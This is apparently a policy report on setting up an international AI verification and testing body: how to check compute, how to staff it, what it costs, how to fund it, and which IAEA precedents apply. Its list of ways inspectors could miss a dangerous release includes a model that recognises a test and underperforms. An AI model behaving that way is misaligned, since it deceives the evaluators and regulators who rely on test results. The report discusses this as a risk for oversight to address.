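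4. Confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

Anyone trying to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so doing the first three well is of limited use if nobody does the fourth. The four tasks don't necessarily cover a company's general security, although Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could reveal whether employees follow the rules.

### Five ways to check

The ratings below draw on the published research of 2025 and 2026. No single method covers all four tasks well.

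| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Intrusion on secrets | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions between a company's reports and other records | Ready | Low to moderate | Auditors, data analysts |
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Missing chips and large undeclared sites | Partly ready | Moderate: reveals locations and capacity | Supply-chain investigators, satellite-image analysts, power engineers |
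| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, altered wiring, machines that should be off | Ready | High | Data-centre engineers, chip specialists |
| Technical checks on hardware | Chips that did something other than the declared work | Pilots only | Low if the devices are secure, high if they aren't | Hardware engineers, cryptographers, machine-learning engineers |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Hidden projects and false records | Ready, but reliability unknown | High, depending on the questions | Trained interviewers, technical advisers, interpreters, lawyers |

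**Declarations** give inspectors something to check. According to Ansari, the thresholds and reporting rules in Europe, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Analysts could compare a company's figures with its cloud provider's records of chips, hours and power. Software has identified AI training in such records with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against someone trying to disguise the work. A company could also split a job among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

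New chips are easier to account for than old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

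If each of those 10,000 chips peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that, together they do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or three times the EU threshold. A site near the limit of satellite detection could therefore train a model that European law presumes to be a systemic risk.

Chips that haven't been made yet are much easier to track than those already sold, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how firms could document every transfer along this chain while inspectors audit stocks and visit the factories. This would stop the number of untraced chips from growing, but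 it wouldn't find the ones already sold.

**On-site inspection** needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as ready to use. Inspectors can count chips, follow cables and see whether a machine is on, but they can't see what it is computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stay off. That would work, but it would also shut down ordinary AI services that nobody wanted to ban.

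Inspectors also remember what they see. According to a Lawfare article, they can't prove they have forgotten a secret, but both sides can examine software line by line to confirm that it records only what it should.

**Technical checks on hardware** are meant to use this advantage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices called network taps copy the data that passes between machines. The system commits the company to a record of that data by storing a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone later alters the data. Inspectors choose random pieces of the record and examine them at a sealed site with no outside connection, where they can rerun the declared work and see whether they get the same result.

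Random sampling keeps this affordable. As with repeated test runs, about 300 checks would very probably catch a company that cheats in 1 per cent of its work. But this works only if the taps capture everything and rerunning the work gives the same result on different machines. Engineers haven't yet demonstrated either at the scale of a frontier data centre.

A cheaper approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires far more data exchange than running a finished one, and the experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirmed that such limits can restrict training while still allowing finished models to run. Ansari doubts this will last, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

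Researchers disagree about when the technical checks will be ready, partly because they have different devices in mind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say engineers might be able to design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work. They also conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. New features inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these, then four more years before enough data centres have the new chips.

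**Interviews and whistleblowing** can start almost immediately and uncover things no sensor would, such as an order to falsify the logs. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret site with 50,000 chips needs builders, electricians and guards as well as researchers, while a small site needs far fewer people and may have nobody willing to talk. Harack and colleagues think interviews can support an agreement but shouldn't be its main safeguard.

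Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each sufficient if fully developed. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic and expect the search for hidden data centres to become impossible as dangerous models need fewer chips. Much of this disagreement comes from their assumptions about scale. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens below that scale. If a few hundred chips are eventually enough to train a dangerous model, counting chips will no longer be an effective safeguard, and governments will have to depend more on testing and incident reports.

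### Checking one commitment

Suppose several states agree that their developers will not release any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without an independent test. The agreement would have to define "release", because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. It would also have to define "independent", since an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may not qualify. Inspectors would then have to check whether developers had complied.

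| Claim to check | Evidence | Inspectors | Legal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company declared every model above the threshold | Training logs, chip counts, cloud bills, power records, interviews | Data-centre engineer, auditor, interviewer | To enter data centres, see the bills, and speak to staff without a manager present |
| An independent tester completed the agreed test before release | The test report and logs, the tester's contract, release records | Test engineer, auditor | To contact the tester directly and read the full report |
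| The company released the model that the tester examined | Matching fingerprints of the tested and released weights | Machine-learning engineer, security engineer | To take a fingerprint from the company's servers at short notice |

The first claim takes the most work to verify. Suppose the inspectors find 20,000 chips that ran for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the total is 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company didn't need a test. At 65 per cent, the total is just over the 10²⁶ threshold and the company did need one. An engineer has to examine the logs and power records to work out the average, because a chip count can't establish it and a company near the threshold has a strong incentive to report the lower figure.

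Inspectors check the test report and the contract, which is easier than repeating the test. They confirm that the tester received the model in time, completed the agreed tasks and didn't depend financially on the result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee such audits. These institutes already employ people who can read the test logs.

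For the third claim, the tester computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and an inspector later does the same on the servers that customers use. The company doesn't have to hand over the weights. But even a harmless repair changes the fingerprint, so the agreement has to specify which changes need a new test. Exempting changes that take little computing would be a mistake, because fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing and could undo the safeguards that the tester examined.

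Most of these legal rights have to come from national law, because a treaty binds governments and the evidence belongs to companies. Each member would have to pass a law that lets the inspectors in and decide what happens when a company refuses.

Even with all of this evidence, the inspectors could miss a dangerous release:

- The company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. This is called distillation.
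- It trains the model at a hidden site, or divides the work among several providers.
- The model recognises the test and underperforms, or the test doesn't cover what the model does best.
- The company later gives the model more computing time for each answer, which makes it more capable without changing the weights.

Counting the teacher model's computing as part of the smaller model's total partly solves the first problem. The others need better tests or better detection. Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest company that has lost its logs or compressed a model before release, so they need a procedure for asking questions before they report a violation.

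States could begin with a weaker check that needs no inspectors or new technology. A few staff could list every large model that companies release publicly, ask each developer for the test report and its date, and publish the names of those that don't reply. This would catch careless developers, though probably not dishonest ones, and would be more than any international body does now.

### Hiring before the tools exist

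One reasonable objection to recruiting for full verification now is that engineers haven't finished the technical tools. An inspectorate founded in 2027 would hire people for jobs that nobody can yet describe, and might train them on devices that never work. Worse, governments might tell the public that inspectors were checking their commitments when the inspectors couldn't do so. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, judged in December in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Even when the tools arrive, the work will keep changing. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, proposes a purpose-built AI inspectorate but expects its inspection protocols to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every 6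 to 24 months.

This is a good argument against hiring a hundred inspectors, but it gives states little reason not to hire ten engineers to find out which tools work. If states wait for a treaty before they start, the five years estimated by Harack and colleagues will begin only once it is signed, and new chip features could take up to eight years.

Small experiments are already possible. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot of network taps and rerun work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a device that records traffic in and out of a data centre. The paper estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, though the device wouldn't help to find hidden data centres. Cankaya,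 in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports from a workshop that ordinary parts are good enough for small, fairly realistic demonstrations. According to Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have also shown that organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data.

A common weakness of these pilots is that the participants want them to succeed. A government hiding a forbidden training run would have intelligence officers, its own chip experts and thousands of machines. A pilot team should therefore include people whose job is to cheat. One group would try to hide a forbidden training run on a rack of chips, while another tried to detect it using only the evidence a treaty would allow. The team could then report how often the cheating went undetected, how many false alarms occurred,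 and what each check cost.

The team would need hardware engineers, a cryptographer, machine-learning engineers and someone who has inspected real sites under another treaty. It could work inside an existing safety institute and would need neither a treaty nor the right to enter any site. Ideally it would include Chinese and American engineers, since each government will want its own people to have attacked a device before trusting it. That is difficult but not far-fetched. American, Chinese and European researchers were already examining the possibilities and limits of such cooperation in November, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

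## Working out staff and budget

A pilot team of ten engineers can fit inside an existing institute, but a body that tests every new frontier model needs its own budget. Finance ministries will want to know how many people it needs and why, and founders often answer vaguely. When the UN's advisory body published its final report, the UN (2024) announced that the proposed scientific panel would have "a small UN secretariat" and that "a small AI office" would coordinate the rest, but "small" could mean four people or forty. Founders with a list of well-defined functions can give a more precise answer, because they can estimate how many weeks of work each output takes.

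### From workload to headcount

For a testing body, the calculation starts with the number of models:

**staff = (models a year × risk areas × person-weeks per area ÷ working weeks a year) × (1 + test-development factor) + fixed posts**

A risk area is a subject that needs its own tests and specialists, such as cyberattacks or biology. Working weeks are the weeks left in the year after holidays, illness and training. The test-development factor is the number of weeks staff spend building and repairing tests for each week they spend using them. Fixed posts are jobs that don't depend on how many models arrive.

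As an illustration, suppose the body tests 12 models a year in 4 areas, each area takes 6 person-weeks, people work 44 weeks a year, the factor is 2, and there are 15 fixed posts.

- 12 × 4 × 6 = 288 person-weeks of testing
- 288 ÷ 44 = 6.5 people to do it
- 6.5 × (1 + 2) = 19.6 people, once test development is included
- 19.6 + 15 = 34.6, or about 35 people

The 15 fixed posts might be a director, five duty officers for an incident desk, three people for security and computer systems, two lawyers, two editors who also deal with national agencies, and two people for finance and recruitment. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, hires a similar mix. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as engineers. It also lists ten kinds of technology specialist, from chip experts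 to social scientists. A body with 20 technical posts could hire two of each kind.

If the number of models doubles to 24, the formula gives about 54 people. If the number stays at 12 but each area takes 10 person-weeks instead of 6, the formula gives about 48. The second change could easily happen without anyone deciding on it, because more capable models need longer and more complicated tests.

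One weakness of the formula is that it assumes test development doubles when the number of models doubles, although testers can use the same test on several models. If the 13 people who build tests could serve all 24 models, the total would be 41. The right figure is probably between 41 and 54, because the more often testers use a test, the sooner it leaks or becomes too easy.

A more serious weakness is that the formula spreads the work evenly over the year. Testing one model takes 24 person-weeks, six for each of four areas. In the earlier cyber example, the testers had one week between receiving the model and sending the warning. If all the work has to be done in that week, the body needs 24 people at once, but it has only about 20 technical staff, including those who build tests. With two weeks it needs 12, which leaves about eight to keep building tests. Founders should therefore negotiate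 access before they fix the headcount, since an extra week with each model could help more than several extra posts.

The same arithmetic works for other functions if founders replace models with countries under review or incidents reported.

### Computing, security and travel

British salaries give a rough idea of the wage bill. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist AISI* advertisement lists a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 at its middle level, and the employer's pension contribution brings the cost to about £126,000. The other figures in this budget are guesses that founders should replace with real quotes.

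| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 technical staff | £126,000 each | £2.5m |
| 15 other staff | £80,000 each | £1.2m |
| Computing | 432,000 attempts at £10 | £4.3m |
| Secure site | Sealed network, guards, vetting | £1.5m |
| Travel | 150 trips at £2,000 | £0.3m |
| Total | | £9.8m |

The budget assumes 9,000 attempts per model in each area, as in the water-company test. Computing is already the largest item at £10 an attempt, and a cost of £50 an attempt would raise the total to about £27 million. Founders can hardly predict this cost, because agents that work longer on each task use more computing.

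*AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) describes a July 2026 warning from the UK's institute that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that policymakers who rely on cheaper ones may underestimate what a model can do. Running fewer or shorter attempts saves money but carries this risk. A body with a fixed computing budget should therefore test fewer models, test each one properly, and state in every report how much computing it used.

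### Checking the result against real bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest existing match for a testing body. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. It tested over 30 models in the two years from November 2023, or about 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The UK government's factsheet for the same report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists five main subjects: cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people.

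With 15 models and five areas, and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives 46 people, less than a quarter of the institute's real staff. Much of the gap is because the institute also studies how to make AI safer, advises ministers, writes testing software that others can use and awards grants. But the estimate of six person-weeks per area may also be too low. Testing alone would occupy 100 technical staff only if each area took nearly 20 person-weeks. Founders could settle this by asking the institute how many person-weeks its last few tests took.

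The AI Security Institute's budget is harder to interpret. Its *About* page gives £66 million a financial year, or about £330,000 per member of staff. The page separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, which a new international body wouldn't have. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute out of £2 billion for AI. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million without giving a period. If spread over the same four years, this would raise the average to £90 million a year.

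The EU AI Office is nearly as large in total, but only about half of its staff enforce the AI Act. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together. The rest includes people who promote AI, for example in a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics", so 71 is a better starting point than 140 for planning a regulator of similar size.

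The UN unit that serves the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). When it opened in January 2025, it had five areas of work, from advising UN leaders to following up the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. The Secretary-General asked for ten new posts for a director, programme, coordination and reporting officers, and administrators. None was for an engineer, so the office could not have tested a model even with all ten. The General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets (ACABQ) recommended converting existing posts instead of creating any of the ten, and member states followed its advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

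For comparison, the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four people. They organise meetings, collect the information that governments exchange and help countries find each other's experts, but they do not carry out inspections.

| Body | Staff | Money | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200, over 100 technical | £66m a year | Testing, research, policy, national security and operations |
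| EU AI Office | Over 140, of whom 71 enforce the AI Act | €46.5m in a 2025 comparison | Enforcement, support for innovation, robotics and policy |
| UN ODET | Converted posts; ten new ones refused | UN budget and gifts | Advice, coordination and meetings, including support for the panel and dialogue |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 4 | Contributions from member states | Meetings, information exchange and help for governments |

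The illustrative body of 35 staff looks plausible, though perhaps a little small, if it only does testing. It would be much too small to do everything the British institute does. A network that only schedules meetings and circulates results could manage with a handful of people.

### Why good candidates may not come

UN pay depends on the grade of a post and the cost of living in the city, so a cybersecurity engineer earns about as much as a conference planner on the same grade. UN staff usually pay no national income tax, which helps with recruitment, but AI companies have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, excluding shares.

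Britain narrowed this gap with a "technical talent allowance" that roughly doubles civil service pay. A researcher at the lowest level in the advertisement above gets £85,000 to £95,000, of which £42,495 is basic salary. At the highest level the package is £125,000 to £135,000, while the director's salary starts at £100,000. An international body could adopt a similar allowance if its members accept that some engineers may earn more than their managers.

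Besides salary, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page offers candidates early access to unreleased models and influence over how governments respond to them. An international body without that access would therefore miss out on good candidates as well as test results from unreleased models.

Slow hiring puts candidates off too. Leading AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which checks that hiring in the British civil service is fair, let the institute fill certain technical roles without open competition, provided it interviewed candidates several times, reported regularly and stayed within set limits. The Commission widened the arrangement after a trial. The arrangement seems a good model for an international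 body, whose member states will worry about favouritism.

The European Commission works more slowly. Candidates for about 40 posts in 2027 had to apply by 8 September 2026, register in a separate database, and then wait for a possible test and interview. The posts still depended on the 2027 budget. Discussing a reorganisation in Britain, House of Lords member Lionel Tarassenko said 12 months is "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported.

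Slow hiring also reduces the average headcount. If people stay for 24 months and each replacement takes six months, every post is empty for six months out of 30, or 20 per cent of the time. A body with 20 technical posts would have 16 technical staff on average. A stay of 24 months is realistic, since the British institute asks recruits to be able to stay at least that long, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing.

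#### Nationality and clearance

The UN Charter puts competence first in hiring, but also asks for staff from as wide a range of countries as possible. A mix of nationalities brings useful languages and wider trust. But in a team of 35, reserving one job for each member state would leave little room to choose by skill. It would be better to balance nationalities across the whole staff over several years than to reserve particular jobs for particular countries.

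The EU call accepts only EU citizens. If an international body hired only citizens of its member states, and the United States and China stayed out, it couldn't employ Americans or Chinese, who probably make up a large share of the people with the right experience. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsors visas.

Security clearance can undo that openness. In Britain, the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. An international body has no security service, so it would depend on its members to vet people, and they may not accept each other's decisions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because they draw on very sensitive knowledge. The government had an interest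 in justifying its own institute, but the argument is hard to dismiss for biological weapons. An international body could leave those tests to national institutes and accept only a summary of the results.

#### Conflicts of interest and short contracts

Many of the best testers have worked for the companies whose models they would test. Jade Leung, one of the British institute's leaders, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Excluding everyone who has worked for these companies would leave few candidates, so the rules have to address specific ties to them. Staff could declare their interests, sell their shares in AI companies, avoid testing a former employer's models for a year or two, and wait some months before joining a company they have tested.

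These rules constrain a small body more than a large one. A body with 20 technical staff split evenly across four areas has five people in each. If two of the five recently left the company whose model needs testing, only three can test it. A long wait before staff can take their next job also discourages applicants, unless the body pays them during the wait.

Contract rules can push people out just as they become useful. The EU posts start with a one-year contract and can last six years at most. The British institute expects its director to stay for three years, although the contract doesn't require it. Three years after the institute opened, its careers page already quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director. A founder can require staff to write down how each test works and hand it to a successor before they leave.

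### Permanent staff, loans, contracts and shared work

Instead of employing everyone it needs, a body can borrow people from governments or institutes for a fixed time (secondment), pay outside experts for particular jobs, or ask national institutes to do some of the work.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence | Cost to the body | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Slow to hire | Good, if contracts are long | High and hard to cut | Best |
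| Secondment | Weeks or months, if the employer agrees | Weaker: the person will go back | Low if the employer keeps paying | Leaves with the person |
| Contracted experts | Often weeks | Depends on their other clients | High per day, nothing between jobs | Poor without good records |
| Shared work among national institutes | Fast where they already have access | Each institute answers to its government | Low, but the institutes pay | Good in the institutes, weak at the centre |

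Secondment is the easiest way for a new body to open quickly, and the Basel Committee relies heavily on it. It suits standards work, where drafters need to know how supervision works in their own countries, better than it suits incident reports. A seconded officer who learns that a company in her own country has been broken into may feel obliged to tell her government before she tells the company. The body needs a written promise from her home employer that it will not ask for such information or punish her for a finding it dislikes.

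If home employers keep paying the salaries of seconded staff, the staff will come mostly from richer countries, which can spare more engineers. A common fund to pay for secondees from poorer countries would partly fix this, but a small country may have only one person with the right skills and need her at home.

Contracts work best for a job with a clear end, such as building a copy of a water company's network. They can also support large-scale research. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have raised £27 million for the Alignment Project, which funds more than 60 outside teams, an average of at most £450,000 each. But contractors can't easily run an incident desk, and a body that contracts out all its tests may have no staff left who can judge whether the tests are any good.

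Sharing work with national institutes saves the most posts. If they took over two of the four risk areas in the example, the formula would give 25 people instead of 35, though the body would need one or two more to coordinate the institutes and check their results. The institutes could take the areas that need security clearance, while the body's own staff tested for problems that cross languages or that no government has much reason to study. But a national institute serves its own ministers first and may drop the shared tests during a crisis, so the agreement should name a second institute that can step in.

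A new testing body would probably do best with a permanent core staff to maintain the tests and records and run the incident desk, and with secondees and national institutes to do the rest. It can then open within months and keep its methods when secondees leave.

### Who pays

**Assessed dues** are compulsory contributions from member states, set by a formula usually based largely on national income. They give the body a steady income, and no single member can attach conditions to its share. They suit the fixed posts and test development, which must continue even in a year with few new models.

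Dues protect the body only if members agree to the total and pay their share. A small AI unit in a large organisation shares in organisation-wide cuts, like the UN's for 2026, even if its workload is rising. The United States and China are together responsible for about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Other members would have to pay more if those two stayed out of the body, and either could leave the testers short of money by paying late if it joined.

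**Voluntary contributions** arrive faster, especially after a scare. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the British institute's extra £120 million to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. That money came from a national budget, but foreign ministries respond to the same news, and their interest may fade before a multilateral body has trained its first recruits.

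Donors can also steer the work through what they choose to fund. If a government pays for three cyber specialists and nobody pays for a linguist, the body will test thoroughly for cyberattacks but barely check for mistranslated medical advice. The director can reduce this problem by publishing a ranked test plan first and asking donors to support all of it. Capping any one donor's share of the budget, perhaps at 20 per cent, would make it easier to refuse a gift with conditions.

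Gifts from companies need stricter rules. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it use their models for free. The lab will look for biological threats, so the conflict of interest is limited, though it may become dependent on two suppliers. If a testing body took the same gift, the companies would decide how many attempts the testers could make on the companies' own models. Tests with fewer attempts can understate what a model can do, so a company could get a more reassuring report by giving fewer credits. Companies should give testers enough free access for the agreed test, and the amount should be written into the agreement before anyone sees a result.

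**Industry fees** charge developers for the work they create. In the illustrative budget, £9.8 million spread over 12 models is about £820,000 each. A large developer could afford this, but a university that releases a model for free might not, so the fee should depend on revenue or computing. Total fee income also rises with the number of models, while income from dues and gifts does not automatically do so.

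Charging AI developers fees risks turning them into customers. The US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and in return it commits to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Deadlines can be useful, but AI companies would also press for shorter and more predictable tests. If the fee is voluntary, they can stop paying after a bad result. It is safer for governments to collect the fee by law and pass it on regardless of the test results. If the United States and China were not members, the members could charge companies only for models sold in their own markets.

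Dues could sensibly cover the 15 fixed posts and the 13 people who develop tests, while fees cover the remaining testers and the computing. If developers released only six models one year, fee income would fall along with the work, but the body would keep its tests and the people who understand them.

### Signs that the staffing is going wrong

The total headcount can hide a shortage of engineers. If eight of the 20 technical posts in the example are empty, the body still has 27 of its 35 staff and can report that 77 per cent of its posts are filled. But only 60 per cent of its technical posts are filled, and one risk area may have nobody. Directors should publish the vacancies in each area and how long each post has been empty.

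The EU AI Office shows how long it can take to carry out a staffing plan. In May 2024 the Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A European Commission web page later gave the number as more than 125, and two years after the original forecast Virkkunen's figure was "more than 140". Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two people had moved from the office to the British institute that year, and compared the office's €46.5 million with the institute's initial £100 million. This comparison slightly overstates Britain's advantage, because the £100 million was not an annual budget. Still, the two public bodies were competing for the same few specialists, and a third would make the shortage worse unless it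 shared staff with them.

Members can check whether donors are choosing the tests by comparing the ranked plan with the tests that staff ran. A donor-funded test near the bottom of the ranking is harmless if the top-ranked tests are finished. But if the body keeps postponing those for lack of money, donors are in effect choosing which tests get run.

A body's mandate can also grow without any increase in staff. States agreed in September 2024 that the UN should have a digital office, received the Secretary-General's staffing proposal in November, and refused the ten posts it requested in December. A UN (2025) press release then announced the office's "strengthened mandate". In 2025 the office also took on much of the work of supporting the panel and the dialogue within existing resources, and the UN's budget cuts followed a few months later.

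The budget committee wanted to know what other UN units already did, and it found that the office's policy and research section had not adequately explained why it needed so much more money. An office can address both concerns with a list of functions and a workload estimate. ACABQ has since repeated that requests arising from new mandates should show existing capacity, workload and the functions of posts "as a matter of course".

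The UN has a procedure for estimating what a mandate will cost before a vote. In 2024, *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39* set out the budget implications of a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war before a General Assembly committee voted to create it. The UN can also add posts. ACABQ (2025), for example, considered a request for 25 new posts and $14.6 million after a series of human rights resolutions. But cost information can still arrive late. A UN budget report records that states negotiating the agreement that led to ODET received the final draft, heard from the Secretariat a day later which paragraphs would cost money, and adopted the agreement the following day.

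An AI body's members could require a staffing estimate for every proposed task while the proposal can still be changed. In the example, a fifth risk area would need about five more people. If the members won't pay for the extra staff, the director should tell them which existing tests will stop.

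## Copying the IAEA or another existing organisation

Once founders know the functions, staff and budget they need, they still have to choose a legal form for the body. Since 2023, politicians who suggest one have usually named the IAEA as the model, but they have not all meant the same thing by it.

### The proposals of 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, made the idea popular in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build AI far beyond human ability. The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. Its staff would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers could deploy a model. Individual countries would decide other questions,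 such as what an AI may say.

In June António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. TRT World, which reported his remarks, listed Rishi Sunak as another supporter of the idea, although Nabil writes that Sunak asked for an AI body modelled on CERN. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case people could infer very little from Sunak's choice of model about what he wanted the new body to do.

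One task on OpenAI's list, restricting deployment, goes beyond what the IAEA does. IAEA inspectors can report that uranium is missing, but they can't order a country to switch off a reactor, and national regulators decide who may build one. A body with that power over AI would be an international licensing office, which governments have never accepted for nuclear power.

The UN's advisory body declined to recommend an agency in 2024, but public figures again compared AI governance to nuclear governance in 2026, after AI systems broke into real networks. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had already learned to govern (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). A day earlier, a candidate for UN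 Secretary-General had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, Digital Journal, 2026).

Other governments asked for legal instruments or tasks instead of an agency. At the General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, and Germany mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A designer could estimate the staff needed for those two jobs in a day or so, but couldn't do that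 for "regulation akin to nuclear weapons".

### Accascina's evaluation unit

Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, argues in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (PassBlue, 2026) that the UN works only on the "demand side" of AI, where countries receive the technology and deal with its effects. He says it has no technical staff on the supply side, where companies build, evaluate and release models. Britain and the United States already test models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should do without the same assurance.

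A recent case supports his argument. In June 2026 a US directive barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Accascina adds that the US government allowed about a hundred institutions to regain access early, all of them American.

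He would start with a small evaluation unit rather than a new agency. It would be built from what the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and the companies would be invited to extend their British and American agreements to it. In return, they would get a certificate that might be trusted in other markets. The computing centre has at least begun to study how to evaluate language models, and in July the Swiss university EPFL (2026) announced a joint paper with it on the subject. However, writing a framework is much easier than testing an unreleased model on a sealed network.

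This function is well defined and has a plausible first step. The historical argument for it is weaker. Accascina says that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the IAEA because each came to prefer seeing what the other was doing. But when the agency was founded in 1957, it did not let either country see the other's weapons programme. Even now, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites inspectors may visit, and the inspectors spend most of their time in countries without nuclear weapons. If negotiators copied that arrangement, UN staff could examine AI developers everywhere except in the United States and China, the two countries Accascina most wants them to enter.

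### How a uranium supplier became an inspectorate

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) marked the anniversary by recalling Article II, which commits the Agency to spreading the benefits of atomic energy. The same article requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Inspection therefore began as a condition of aid. The Agency could check material it had supplied and inspect wherever else governments asked it to.

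Few countries got their uranium through the Agency, because the United States and other suppliers dealt with them directly. The inspectors' main job came from a separate treaty, the NPT, which took effect in 1970, 13 years after the Agency was founded. The treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

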